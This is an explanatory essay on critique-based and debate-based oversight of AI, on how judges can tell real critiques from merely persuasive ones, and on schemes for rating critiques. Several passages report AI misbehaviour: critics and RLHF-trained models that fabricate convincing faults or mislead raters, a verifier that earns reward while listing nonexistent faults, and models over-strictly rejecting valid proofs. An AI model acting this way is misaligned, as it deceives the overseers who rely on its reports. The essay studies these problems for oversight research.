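# Telling substantive critiques from merely persuasive ones in AI-generated criticism

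## What a substantive critique is, and what an assigned verdict takes away

Critique-based oversight is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is hard to check. One model produces a piece of work, such as a program, a proof, or a summary of a long document. A critic, which may be another model or a person, writes down what is wrong with it. A judge, also a model or a person, reads the work and the criticism, then decides whether to accept the work or, during training, how much reward to give the model that produced it. The critic is needed because the judge could not easily find the faults alone. But a language model can write a confident, technical-sounding objection to almost anything, and a judge who needs help finding faults may also struggle to tell when an alleged fault isn't real.

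A toy case shows the difficulty. The following Python function should return the largest number in a list.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function starts with a guess of 0, stored in `best`, then goes through the list and replaces the guess whenever it finds a larger number. Suppose one critic objects that it fails when every number is negative, since given −3 and −1 it returns 0, which is not in the list. Anyone can confirm this by following the loop by hand. Another critic writes that the function mishandles its running state. This critic claims that because `best` changes during the pass, a large value near the start can get lost when smaller values follow it, so the result depends on the order of the list. An experienced programmer might well say this about some other program, but it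 is false here because the `if` line lets only larger numbers replace the guess.

The objection about negative numbers is substantive because it is true of the work and matters to whether the work is right. The objection about lost values is fabricated, and if it convinces the judge, it is merely persuasive. Awkwardly, both critics correctly conclude that the function is wrong.

### Where the idea came from

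The proposal to have AI systems criticise each other for a human's benefit goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). They distinguished three kinds of task, in order of difficulty: those people can demonstrate, those people can't perform but can judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, and those where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. For the third kind, they suggested training systems both to answer and to point out flaws in answers. Since a reported flaw may itself be mistaken, the systems would also learn to point out flaws in the criticisms. They designed a game in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human picks the winner. In one example, one agent proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second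 replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used a simpler setup with one critic and no reply. They trained language models to criticise summaries and showed the critiques to human labellers, who then found about 50% more faults. They expected assessing a critique to be easier than assessing the work, much as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. But they listed as a limitation that a misleading critique of a good output may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

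Developers want such help because the usual alternative is to reward whatever a human reviewer approves of. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, argue that an expert whose fee depends on how good an answer looks to a non-expert has a strong incentive to be persuasive, and that on large tasks an answer that looks good may not be good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, add that this kind of training concentrates the remaining errors among the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A critic could point out those mistakes, but a critic whose own reward depends on the judge's approval is under the same pressure, and its errors should concentrate in the same places.

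When the method works, it gives the judge a smaller question to answer. In one case that Elasky and colleagues describe, a program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total *s*. The program rejected requests where *s* was less than *n*. That check is too weak because the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from a root with every other node attached directly to it (the root's subtree has *n* nodes, and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have one each). An AI judge working without a critic retraced the sample inputs, made a tidy table of checks and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge had a specific bound to derive and a failing case to try. The request *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 is impossible because the minimum is 5, and the judge changed its verdict without having to become an expert in competitive programming.

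### Three tests

A substantive critique has to pass three tests. The fault exists, it matters to the conclusion, and the reasons given support it.

Existence is the easiest to make precise. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is an item that lets someone check the claim from a small part of the work. A witness could be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. A verifier with a fixed limit on effort then upholds the witness, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The critique counts as valid only if the verifier upholds it. For the function above, the list containing −3 and −1 is a witness. The objection about lost values has no witness, and none can be found, because no list, however ordered, produces the failure. Marro and colleagues say that some domains, including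 subjective evaluation, lack such witnesses, and there the judge has only argument to go on.

A fault can be real without mattering. Renaming the uninformative `x` would not change the numbers the function returns. This issue often comes up in mathematical proofs, because a long proof may contain several small slips and one error that invalidates it. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a benchmark of 888 model-written proofs, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors, which break the chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, such as a slip of notation, which a minor correction would fix. The experts had to read each proof to the end, since the first error is often not the one that determines whether the proof holds.

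Whether a flaw matters also depends on what the work set out to do. The function returns 0 for an empty list, which counts against it only if someone will eventually give it one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about philosophy. The objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite is reasonable in general, but nearly irrelevant against someone who has defended utilitarianism only for finite cases.

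The test of support catches a less obvious failure, in which a critique identifies a real and important fault but explains it wrongly. A critic might say that the function fails on lists of negative numbers because Python compares negative numbers by size and ignores the sign. The real cause is the starting guess of 0, and a programmer who trusted the critic would rewrite the comparison and leave that guess in place. A judge who checks only whether the function fails on negative numbers will accept this critique. That is harmless for some purposes, such as rejecting the answer, but not for others, such as repairing the answer or deciding whether to reward the critic.

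The expert ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected loosely match these tests. Their raters scored correctness (how much of what the critique says is true), centrality (how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false) and strength (how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims). A critique made entirely of true remarks can get full marks for correctness and refute nothing. A wrong illustrative example lowers correctness but will usually leave strength unchanged, provided the argument stands without it. An appeal to authority adds no strength. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" may be an accurate report, but it gives no reason to reject dualism that a reader could examine.

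### Right verdict, wrong reasons

A critique contains a verdict on the work and reasons for it, and either can be good when the other is bad. We need a correct function as well as a faulty one to show all four combinations. The repaired version starts from the first number in the list instead of from 0, and we assume every list contains at least one number.

| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
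| **Right verdict** (rejects the faulty function) | It returns 0 for −3 and −1 | Smaller values that come later overwrite the largest |
| **Wrong verdict** (rejects the repaired function) | Strictly, impossible; the near miss is a true remark that does not matter: it compares the first number with itself | Smaller values that come later overwrite the largest |

Strictly, nothing can belong in the lower left box, because reasons that passed all three tests would make the verdict right. In practice, a critique ends up there when the critic exaggerates an accurate observation into a ground for rejection, which strong models often do. Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5-xhigh, an OpenAI model running at its highest reasoning setting, had rejected a valid proof, and they attributed 94 to excessive strictness. The model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations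 or unimportant choices of notation as real errors.

The upper right box, a bad critique of a bad answer, causes more trouble because the outcome doesn't reveal the problem. The critic correctly said the answer was bad, and the judge agreed. Cooper and colleagues give a philosophical example. Somebody claims to derive an "ought" from an "is" by arguing that one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another replies that the second premise introduces it, since calling all of her beliefs true includes endorsing her beliefs about what people ought to do. Both conclude that the derivation fails, but only the second critic is right about why. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia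 believes, which is a fact about her, whatever the belief is about.

Three expert raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its precision. Cooper and colleagues picked this example as one of that model's largest mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

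Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in their benchmark, but the figure fell to 55.1% when the scoring also required its reasons to agree with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with explanations that didn't fully match the experts'. That gap is too large to ignore, even though some of those explanations were incomplete rather than invented and another model did the comparing. That model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

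A label on an answer therefore cannot replace a label on a critique. Labels on answers are easy to get by running tests or looking up the solution, so it is tempting to count every objection to a wrong answer as a good one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how this causes problems in training in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The main part of its reward was one minus the distance between its score and an expert's. A verifier could therefore get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist. To fix this, they added meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score.

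### What the verdict was worth

Like the critics discussed so far, critics in some procedures decide for themselves what to say. In the protocol of Marro and colleagues, the critic must either accept the answer or produce an objection with a witness, and in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, it may agree or disagree. Other procedures give the critic an assigned verdict, a conclusion it must argue for whether or not it is true. A simple calculation shows what the judge loses when the verdict is assigned.

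Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic that is free to stay silent objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It objects to 240 wrong answers and 70 correct ones, so an answer that draws an objection has a 77% chance (240 in 310) of being wrong. The judge learns this before reading the objection. Silence is also informative, because only 60 of the 690 answers that draw no objection are wrong, or about 9%, compared with 30% of all the answers.

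If the critic is told to object every time, it raises 1,000 objections, 300 of them to wrong answers. The chance that an answer is wrong given an objection is then 30%, the same as without the critic. A judge who doesn't know about the instruction and assumes the critic chose to object will put the chance of error at 77% instead of 30%.

The judge has to get any further evidence from the text of the objection. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of the objections to the 300 wrong answers and 40% of the objections to the 700 correct ones. That makes 225 accepted objections to wrong answers and 280 to correct ones, so an accepted objection raises the chance of error only to 225 in 505, or 45%. Most of the answers this judge rejects are correct. If the judge can cut the 40% to 10%, the number of accepted objections to correct answers falls to 70 and the chance of error rises to 76%, about the same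 as when a free critic chose to object. Improving the other rate helps much less. A judge who accepted all the objections to wrong answers, but still accepted 40% of the objections to correct ones, would reach only 52%.

Evidence multiplies the odds of error by a ratio, which is how often the evidence appears with wrong answers divided by how often it appears with correct ones. The odds start at 3 to 7. The free critic's objection multiplies them by 8, while the assigned critic's multiplies them by 1 and so leaves them unchanged. The judge's acceptance multiplies them by about 1.9 in the worse case and by 7.5 in the better one. Being hard to convince therefore doesn't in itself make a judge's acceptance better evidence. If a judge accepts one objection in twenty whether or not the answer is wrong, the ratio is 1 and an acceptance gives no evidence of error.

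A judge that reads a critique without checking it can misjudge true objections as well as false ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the full paper on the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, distinguishes verification, in which the judge does its own work, such as tracing the code, from shortcuts, such as restating a debater's claim as if that verified it. In one experiment, a critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that credited the program with a special case for zero, which the code did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

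These acceptance rates are invented for illustration, but any such rates would be limited because they depend on whether each answer is wrong, not on whether the critique of it is sound. Some of the 225 accepted objections to wrong answers may cite made-up flaws in answers that are wrong for other reasons. A judge could even ignore the critiques, solve each problem itself, and accept any objection to an answer it already thought wrong. Its two rates might look excellent, but they would reflect its ability to solve the problems rather than its ability to recognise a real objection.

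### Why anyone assigns verdicts

Assigning a verdict discards a lot of information, but it is useful partly because a critic allowed to approve may do so too readily. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. An instruction to find something wrong forces the critic to search. Saunders and colleagues "forced" their model in this way to criticise every answer, including perfect ones. They also had the same model estimate whether the answer had any flaws and whether a given critique was helpful, which restores some of the information the forced verdict removed. Without a step like that, a critic forced to criticise a correct answer must settle for something trivial or make something up.

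Debate experiments assign verdicts for another reason, so that the judge hears both sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge had to answer a question about a story without having read it. Two debaters who had read it were randomly assigned to defend the two possible answers. If they had chosen for themselves, they would often have picked the same answer, leaving the judge no opposing case to compare it with. When answers are assigned, a debater's defense of one is no evidence that it is correct, but each debater has a reason to expose the weaknesses in the other's case. In the original debate game of Irving and colleagues, the agents state their own answers, which may be the same.

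The remaining reason is to see how judges cope when things go badly. Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies. The adviser is assigned the correct answer half of the time and the incorrect one otherwise. They describe this as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful and may mislead them without being asked to, whereas a consultant assigned the incorrect answer is explicitly told to mislead the judge.

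Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant would probably be right more than half of the time, so judges' accuracy in consultancy doesn't predict their accuracy with an ordinary chatbot. The even split sets a baseline of 50%, because a judge who always or never believes the adviser will be right half of the time. The stories were fictional, which left almost no room for guessing from general knowledge, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from the exchange with the adviser and the passages the adviser chose to quote.

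## Choosing a scheme for rating critiques

Testing whether a judge recognises substantive critiques requires a set of critiques already rated for substance. Researchers have rated arguments for years, but mostly short ones from online debates, and often only to learn which ones people find convincing. How convincing a reader finds an objection depends on both its soundness and the skill of its wording, so a rating scheme is useful here only if raters can use it to judge the two separately.

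### One score for convincingness

In the simplest scheme, people read two arguments about the same claim and pick the more convincing one. UKPConvArg, a corpus from 2016, contains these choices for about 16,000 pairs of arguments on 32 topics. Around 2020, IBM produced several similar datasets for Project Debater, its debating system. Cooper and colleagues note that in all these datasets, crowd workers gave each argument a single rating or compared two, and that the arguments are only a sentence or two long. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) say in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* that such narrow, practical ratings are popular partly because crowd workers can easily supply them.

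Preferences don't show why people chose as they did. Suppose twenty people compare the two objections to the `largest` function, the true one about negative numbers and the fabricated one about lost values. Ten trace the loop and choose the true objection. The other ten don't trace it and choose the fabricated one because it describes a mechanism and sounds like it came from someone who has debugged a lot of code. Each objection gets ten votes, the same result as if both were equally good and people's tastes differed.

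A comparison must also have a winner, so if both objections are fabricated, the better written one still wins. Scoring each argument separately avoids that problem, but a single score still combines accuracy with importance. A true remark about a badly named variable and a false report of a fatal bug may both end up in the middle of the scale, the first because it is trivial and the second because it is false.

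### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) surveys theories of what makes an argument good and arranges them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. These are overall quality, its three main components, and eleven parts of those components.

Cogency is the logical component. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for drawing it. Effectiveness is the rhetorical component, or how well the argument persuades its audience. It covers the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness and arrangement. Reasonableness is about the argument's place in the wider debate. An argument is reasonable if the audience can accept the way it is put, and if it is relevant to settling the issue and goes far enough towards settling it. The taxonomy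 therefore applies acceptability, relevance and sufficiency twice, once to the argument alone and once to its place in the wider debate.

These distinctions help raters locate the flaw in the fabricated objection to `largest`. The objection is clear, orderly and suitably technical, so it deserves a good score for effectiveness. Its premises are relevant and would be sufficient if they were true, since a function that loses large values is broken. It fails only on acceptability, because its claim that smaller values overwrite larger ones is false.

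But a premise can be acceptable without being true. A reader who hasn't traced the loop may reasonably accept the premise, and would then rate the objection as cogent. The taxonomy also has no dimension for how seriously the objection, if correct, would undermine the criticised work. Global relevance comes closest, but it was meant for arguments in a public debate, where there may be no particular work to repair.

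The taxonomy came with the Dagstuhl corpus, 320 arguments from web debates that experts rated on all 15 dimensions. Lauscher and colleagues later built a larger corpus, GAQCorpus, with 5,285 arguments of 70 to 200 words: 2,085 answers from Yahoo! Answers, 2,100 posts from debate forums and 1,100 restaurant reviews from Yelp. They count a review as an argument because the text supports the star rating. In 13 pilot studies, linguists and crowd workers tested successive versions of the guidelines. The linguists struggled to tell all 15 dimensions apart, so in the final scheme raters score only overall quality and the three main components. The guidelines still include the finer dimensions, as questions to guide the rater.

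The table shows agreement between experts and crowd workers as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The first two rows come from 200 arguments in the Dagstuhl corpus. One crowd had already rated these arguments when Lauscher and colleagues had a new crowd rate them with simpler guidelines.

| Experts compared with | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
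|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier crowd, Dagstuhl arguments | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| New crowd, Dagstuhl arguments | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GAQCorpus crowd, question-and-answer posts | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| GAQCorpus crowd, debate posts | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GAQCorpus crowd, restaurant reviews | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

None of these figures is high, and the GAQCorpus figures measure agreement between averaged votes, so two individual raters would usually agree less. The debate posts, which most resemble critiques, have the lowest agreement.

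This disagreement could be noise or a legitimate difference of view. Averaging several votes removes noise, but averaging two defensible views may produce a view that nobody holds. Some of the disagreement was clearly noise, because agreement on reasonableness rose from 0.13 to 0.48 with the new guidelines, and simpler instructions are very unlikely to have changed what people believed about the arguments (though the new crowd may also have been better at the task).

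In other cases, the raters interpret the text differently. One post in the pilot studies defends a government's right to censor speech. The writer says "um", capitalises "Our Leader" and ends by saying that if everyone agreed with him there would be no need for firing squads. Three linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. The post is weak as a sincere defence of censorship but rather good as satire, so the average of 2.7 fits neither reading.

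*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) examines 24 datasets that preserve each annotator's own labels, which researchers could use to study such differences instead of averaging them away. It also reports that dataset builders disclose too little about who the annotators were, and that the annotators lack social diversity. Keeping individual labels seems clearly right for effectiveness, because if effectiveness means success with an audience, and audiences differ, then a disagreement between raters is a finding. But raters can simply be wrong about cogency. Whether smaller values overwrite larger ones in the loop doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, and a rater who thinks they do is mistaken. The hard cases lie in between, as when two competent people want different amounts of evidence before they call the premises sufficient.

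### A rubric made for critiques

Cooper and colleagues designed their dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), for critiques. Each entry pairs a position with a critique of it, and raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven items. Centrality, strength and correctness came up in the earlier discussion of the three tests, but their exact definitions matter to anyone using them.

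Centrality is the proportion of the position that would fail if the claims under attack were false, whether or not the critique shows that they are. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either one would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because without X the chance of Z falls from 75% to 50%. Centrality is also low when a critique misreads the position and attacks a claim it doesn't make. For example, if somebody writes that perfect memory makes AI agents *potentially* dangerous, and a critic responds by describing a harmless agent that remembers a great deal, the critic has only refuted the claim that memory *necessarily* makes agents dangerous. The critique's centrality is very low, though its strength may be high.

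Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. A reader who was certain of those claims should be only 70% confident in them after a critique of strength 0.3. The critic's tone has no effect on this score. "X is wrong for reasons A, B and C" and "X may not hold for reasons A, B and C" are equally strong, because the reasons are the same. A complaint that would fit any position, such as "this position doesn't justify its claims", normally gets 0.

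Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, weighted by how much each statement matters to it. Raters must work through logical and mathematical claims as far as is practical. They need to look up empirical claims only when that is easy, and otherwise they may estimate how likely the claim is to be true. This saves effort and is reasonable for philosophy, but raters may not catch a critic who invents a plausible statistic.

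Clarity is how precisely a reader who makes an effort can tell what the critique means. A dense proof can score 1 even if it takes an hour to follow, but ambiguity lowers the score, however fluent the writing. In the taxonomy, by contrast, clarity is one of the things that help an argument persuade. Cooper and colleagues included clarity partly because of obfuscated arguments, a problem from debate research in which an argument is too tangled for anyone to find the error in it.

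Dead weight is the share of the text that doesn't argue, clarify, or supply relevant information. A typical example is saying that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" without naming any. Bad arguments don't count as dead weight, because they are still attempts to argue. The single-issue score records whether the critique keeps to one point, which describes the critique more than it measures its quality.

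Raters set the overall score by multiplying strength by centrality and then adjusting the result. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while errors and waffle might reduce a complete refutation from 1 to 0.5. The overall score therefore depends partly on the quality of the writing, so the unadjusted product is a better measure for anyone who wants to exclude it.

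Two further rules stop critics from getting credit for easy points. If a position has several plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one on which the critique does worst, so a critic can't score well by attacking only the silliest reading. Raters also give no credit for a point that anyone who held the position would obviously know already. For example, an advocate of policy X already knows that it could have other downsides, so a critic gets no credit for saying so without naming one.

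### Why strength and centrality go together

Scoring strength and centrality separately helps raters think, but the separate numbers are unreliable. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion. The critic is right that it fails the criterion but wrong that the criterion matters. A rater who takes the target to be "approval voting is good" will record high centrality and low strength, perhaps 0.9 and 0.1. Another rater may take the target to be "approval voting meets this criterion" and record a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 0.9. The two raters agree completely about the critique, and the product of their scores is 0.09 in both cases.

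Something like this happened with a real critique in the dataset, which argued that approval voting still forces voters to think strategically. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to settle disagreements over either number alone, and they compare models with experts only on the product.

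Multiplying centrality by strength also makes it pointless to pad a critique with extra objections. Suppose a critique addresses only one of two equally important claims and refutes it, which gives a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 1. Adding a failed attack on the other claim raises centrality to 1 but halves strength, so the product stays at 0.5. The false material lowers the correctness score instead. This is the right result for someone deciding whether the position survives, but a judge with limited time might well prefer the critic who made only the good objection.

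### The Aunt Dahlia critiques, item by item

The derivation of an "ought" from Aunt Dahlia's beliefs shows which items require real checking. In the dataset, Critique 1 is the mistaken reply that the first premise already contains an "ought", and Critique 3 is the correct reply that the second premise introduces it. Both open with almost the same sentence, accepting that the argument is valid but denying that it derives an "ought" from an "is". The table gives the three experts' scores and Claude Opus 4's.

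| Item | Critique 1, experts | Critique 1, Claude Opus 4 | Critique 3, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

On Critique 1, the model gave the same scores as the experts for centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, all of which a rater can score without checking whether the objection is true. The model got strength and correctness wrong, and therefore the overall score too. The two critiques have almost the same scores on the other four items.

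The model's written reasoning began with a correct description of the first premise as a claim about what somebody believes. The mistake came in the assessment of strength, which said that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content" and labelled this a well-known fallacy without testing the objection. One test would have been to suppose that Bertie has no duty to marry anybody. The first premise could still be true, because Aunt Dahlia could be mistaken. The duty follows only when the second premise rules out her being mistaken. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that showing the model worked examples prevented some such failures but not all.

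### Right by accident

Critique 1 is at least clearly wrong. Vague critiques are harder to rate, especially when they point towards a good objection without stating it. A critic might write that the starting value in `largest` "may be problematic" and then explain that starting from 0 makes the loop slow on long lists. The starting value is the fault, but the explanation suggests that the critic has no idea why. Cooper and colleagues report that language models sometimes make a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then write something that shows they didn't understand it.

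The rubric supports two different ratings here. Adding a wrong example to a sound point normally shouldn't affect the point's strength, so the critique would get full credit. But the rubric makes an exception for additions that change what the earlier words mean. If the example shows that the critic was talking about speed all along, the critique should get no credit. Raters who already know about the negative numbers will also tend to read that objection into the vague sentence, and the tendency grows with expertise. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing positions that can be refuted only at some length, because it's much harder to mistake a vague paragraph for a sophisticated argument than for an obvious one.

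### How far the LMCA raters agree

The September 2025 version of LMCA has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people supplied the remaining 512 of the 1,458 ratings. Rating a short critique takes around 5 to 15 minutes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a subset of 287 positions and 763 critiques, all written by people.

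To see how far the raters agreed, four of them independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of these. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences on each item, where 0 means identical ratings. Before the discussion, each rater's average distance from the group's eventual average was between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, it was between 0.058 and 0.069.

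Hours of conversation might produce agreement for social reasons, whatever the instructions. Cooper's review of her own ratings before the discussion is a better clue. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, she rechecked most of her own with the best AI judges' ratings at hand, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. (She thought the AI ratings helped little compared with checking again.) Most of her improvement therefore came before any discussion, which suggests that a good part of the original disagreement was ordinary error. However, her own ratings are part of that average, which makes the comparison look somewhat better than it should.

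The discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Many had come from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Large differences on correctness were often easy to settle because someone had estimated the proportion of true claims by eye and got it wrong. Raters also agreed closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion. This is encouraging because the approach assumes that people who disagree about philosophy can still agree about arguments.

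Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the position that only interference by other people can limit freedom, so poverty doesn't. The critic compares a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth, and says it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. One rater scored this critique 0.35 overall, and three others scored it between 0.70 and 0.78. Its quality depends on how compelling one finds the comparison, which no rubric will settle. The last disagreement was about a proposal to enforce ethnic mixing in housing, which a critic attacked for overriding people's right to choose their neighbours. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters couldn't agree whether the proposal had already taken that drawback into account.

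For critiques like these, reporting a range would be better than reporting a single correct score. In the middle of the strength scale, the raters occasionally found no concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3, though they usually found one for a difference such as that between 0.01 and 0.1. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, gives an estimated ceiling of about 0.85 for the correlation between any rater's scores, human or model, and the experts' average overall scores. These numbers can't be compared with the alphas for GAQCorpus, which correct for chance. Even rather careless raters will differ little on a collection full of weak critiques. Four of the six raters also co-wrote the dataset's paper, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

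### Checking objections claim by claim

Raters can judge reviews of scientific papers more reliably, because they can check the criticisms against the paper. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 reviews of 41 papers rejected by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The public version of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read, whereas an accepted paper may have been revised since. Researchers in the field highlighted 168 passages in which a reviewer disputed something the paper claimed. They were able to link 120 of these to the claims in dispute, and they labelled the type of complaint, how subjective it was and how far they agreed with it.

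On a pilot set of five reviews, the annotators agreed well when identifying some types of complaint, with an alpha of 0.78 for novelty and 0.52 for related work. They agreed much less on whether a complaint was well founded, which is the question that matters here, with an alpha below 0.2. Ou and colleagues regard this as typical of real peer review, although five reviews are too few to say much about how typical it is.

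They also tested four AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. The models labelled complaints about as consistently as people did but were worse at finding the disputed claim. When asked to find a weakness in a claim themselves, they gave a different objection from the reviewer's more than 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. A different objection can still be valid, but many of these were generic, and some denied that the paper discussed a claim at all. When the models rewrote reviewers' complaints to make them more specific, they tended to make them politer or spell out what was already implied. They sometimes deleted line numbers and quotation marks, which made the disputed claim harder to find.

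Linking an objection to a claim doesn't establish that the objection is true. A reviewer may dispute a real sentence on page 4 for a reason that page 5 shows to be false. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, also look for such evidence elsewhere in the paper. They used reviews from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A language model split the reviews into single claims and picked out the concrete ones, meaning factual statements and requests that the paper itself could settle. "The evaluation omits an important baseline" is concrete, while "the techniques look incremental" is not.

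For 101 of the papers, another model call then compared each claim with the text. The model could mark a criticism as refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words of the paper that contradicted it. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the paper and downgraded the verdict if it didn't. For example, one reviewer was surprised to find no mention of a paper by de Haan and colleagues on imitation learning, and the model quoted the sentence that discusses it. The model could uphold a criticism that something was missing only after searching for it under at least three terms and not finding it. Of 5,527 concrete claims, the model refuted 18.2% and upheld 34.1%. The rest were partly answered, impossible to settle from the text or unclear.

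Neither figure is an error rate for reviewers. The check can uphold only complaints that something is missing, so a reviewer who correctly spots a wrong number in a table or a bad step in a proof gets no credit. The refuted share may be too high, because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers. An author who read "you don't cite de Haan" could have added the citation afterwards, and 89% of the refuted claims were complaints that something was missing. The program guarantees that the quotation exists, but a language model decides whether it answers the objection. The checker got 48 of 50 verdicts right in a test with planted errors, but the missing item was always a sentence copied straight from a paper, which is an easy case.

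Even so, the results undermine two easier ways of deciding which objections are good: trusting those that several critics make independently, and trusting those that the person in charge accepts. Claims that the other committee also raised were no more likely to be upheld, and no less likely to be refuted, than claims it had not raised. Area chairs, who read the reviews and write up the decision, repeated 57% of the issues that three or more reviewers had raised and 6% of those that only one had raised. Among the issues from a single reviewer, they repeated refuted ones about as often as upheld ones. A critic rewarded for persuading an area chair would therefore do well to repeat the other critics' objections.

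Rating an AI critic by its overlap with human reviews would be just as risky. Only about a third of reviewers' claims had a match in the other committee's reviews, so a new objection may be one that the humans overlooked. *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark for AI reviewers built on 3,900 conference papers, therefore skips any category of issue that the human reviews leave out. It also uses the discussion among reviewers, authors and meta-reviewers to filter out unreliable reviews. An author's reply is useful evidence because authors have the most reason to find the passage that refutes a bad objection, but they also have reasons to dispute good ones.

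Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to turn common, checkable complaints into a list of questions for future reviewers. In a small experiment, 20 people ranked NeurIPS papers with and without a list of 100 such questions that a model had already answered. They ordered 48% of pairs differently from the conference's own scores without the list, and 22% with it. However, reviewers who share a list may all neglect what isn't on it. In simulations, a list lowered the error of small committees, but a committee of about ten on one dataset and five on the other did as well without one.

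### Matching the scheme to the use

A convincingness score from the intended audience is the right way to measure persuasion, and a more elaborate scheme would only make this harder. Such scores also help identify the critiques that are most important for testing a judge, those that readers find convincing but experts rate near 0. They should not be the reward for a critic, because they would reward convincing objections whether or not they were true.

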